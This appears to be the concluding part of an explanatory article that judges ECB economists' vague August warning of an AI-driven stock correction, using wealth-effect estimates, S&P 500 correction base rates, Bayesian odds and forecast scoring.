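The severe consequences that the economists feared for the euro area were not really tested. If households' €440 billion of technology shares had moved exactly with the Nasdaq, they would have lost about €40 billion between 17 August and 4 December. At the American estimate of 3.2 cents of spending per dollar of lost wealth, households would spend €1.3 billion less a year, under 0.01% of euro area GDP. In the United States, consumer confidence rose in November and December. Employers there cut 6,000 jobs in November, but the fall in share prices is unlikely to have affected hiring so quickly, since most of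 it happened that same month.

### How often the S&P 500 falls 10%

Chris Larkin of the broker E*TRADE, quoted by Inquisitr, counts 15 corrections from record highs since 1983, or about one every 2.9 years. Five of them became bear markets, which are falls of at least 20%. The average since 1950 is closer to one correction every two years, partly because it also includes falls from peaks that were not records.

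If corrections arrived at random at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing at least one would be

chance = 1 − e^(−time allowed ÷ average gap between corrections)

| Time allowed | One every 2.9 years | One every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 95 days (17 August to 20 November) | 9% | 12% |
| 1 year | 29% | 39% |
| 3 years | 64% | 78% |
| 10 years | 97% | 99% |

Corrections are more likely when markets are already volatile, so these figures are rough, but they show how much the chance of a correction depends on the time allowed. A prediction in August that the S&P 500 would enter a correction by the end of November would deserve some credit, since the chance of that in ordinary times was only about one in ten. Andersson and colleagues set no time limit, and over ten years such a prediction is almost certain to be right.

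How much the event should change a reader's mind can be written as

odds after = odds before × (chance of the event if the economists are right ÷ chance if they are wrong)

A reader might have thought in August that the economists' argument was as likely to be right as wrong. If the argument implies a 20% chance of a correction within 95 days, against 10% if it is wrong, a correction in that period moves the odds to two to one in the economists' favour. If it implies only a 12% chance, the odds move to just 1.2 to one. The economists gave no number, but they said the timing was unknowable, which suggests the lower figure.

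### Why the forecast is hard to refute

Because the August post gives no date, size or starting level for the fall, different readers can look at the same prices and reach different verdicts:

| What "a correction" might mean | 20 November | 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 below its level on the day of the post | Yes | Yes |
| At least 10% below its record | Yes | No |
| At least 10% below its level on the day of the post | Yes | No |
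| At least 20% below its record | No | No |

Someone could cite the first row to argue that the economists were right, or the last row to argue that the fall they warned about hasn't happened.

The forecast would have been testable if the economists had given, for example, a 60% chance of the S&P 500 closing below 6,196, which is 20% under its level on 17 August, before the end of 2028. Forecasters often score such predictions by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The 60% forecast would score 0.16 if the index fell that far and 0.36 if it didn't. Somebody who thought AI made no difference, and gave the fall a 25% chance, would score 0.56 if it happened and 0.06 if it didn't. One forecast would prove little, because an event with a 60% chance fails to happen four times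 in ten, but a published series would show whether the ECB's economists can recognise a dangerous boom better than somebody using only base rates.
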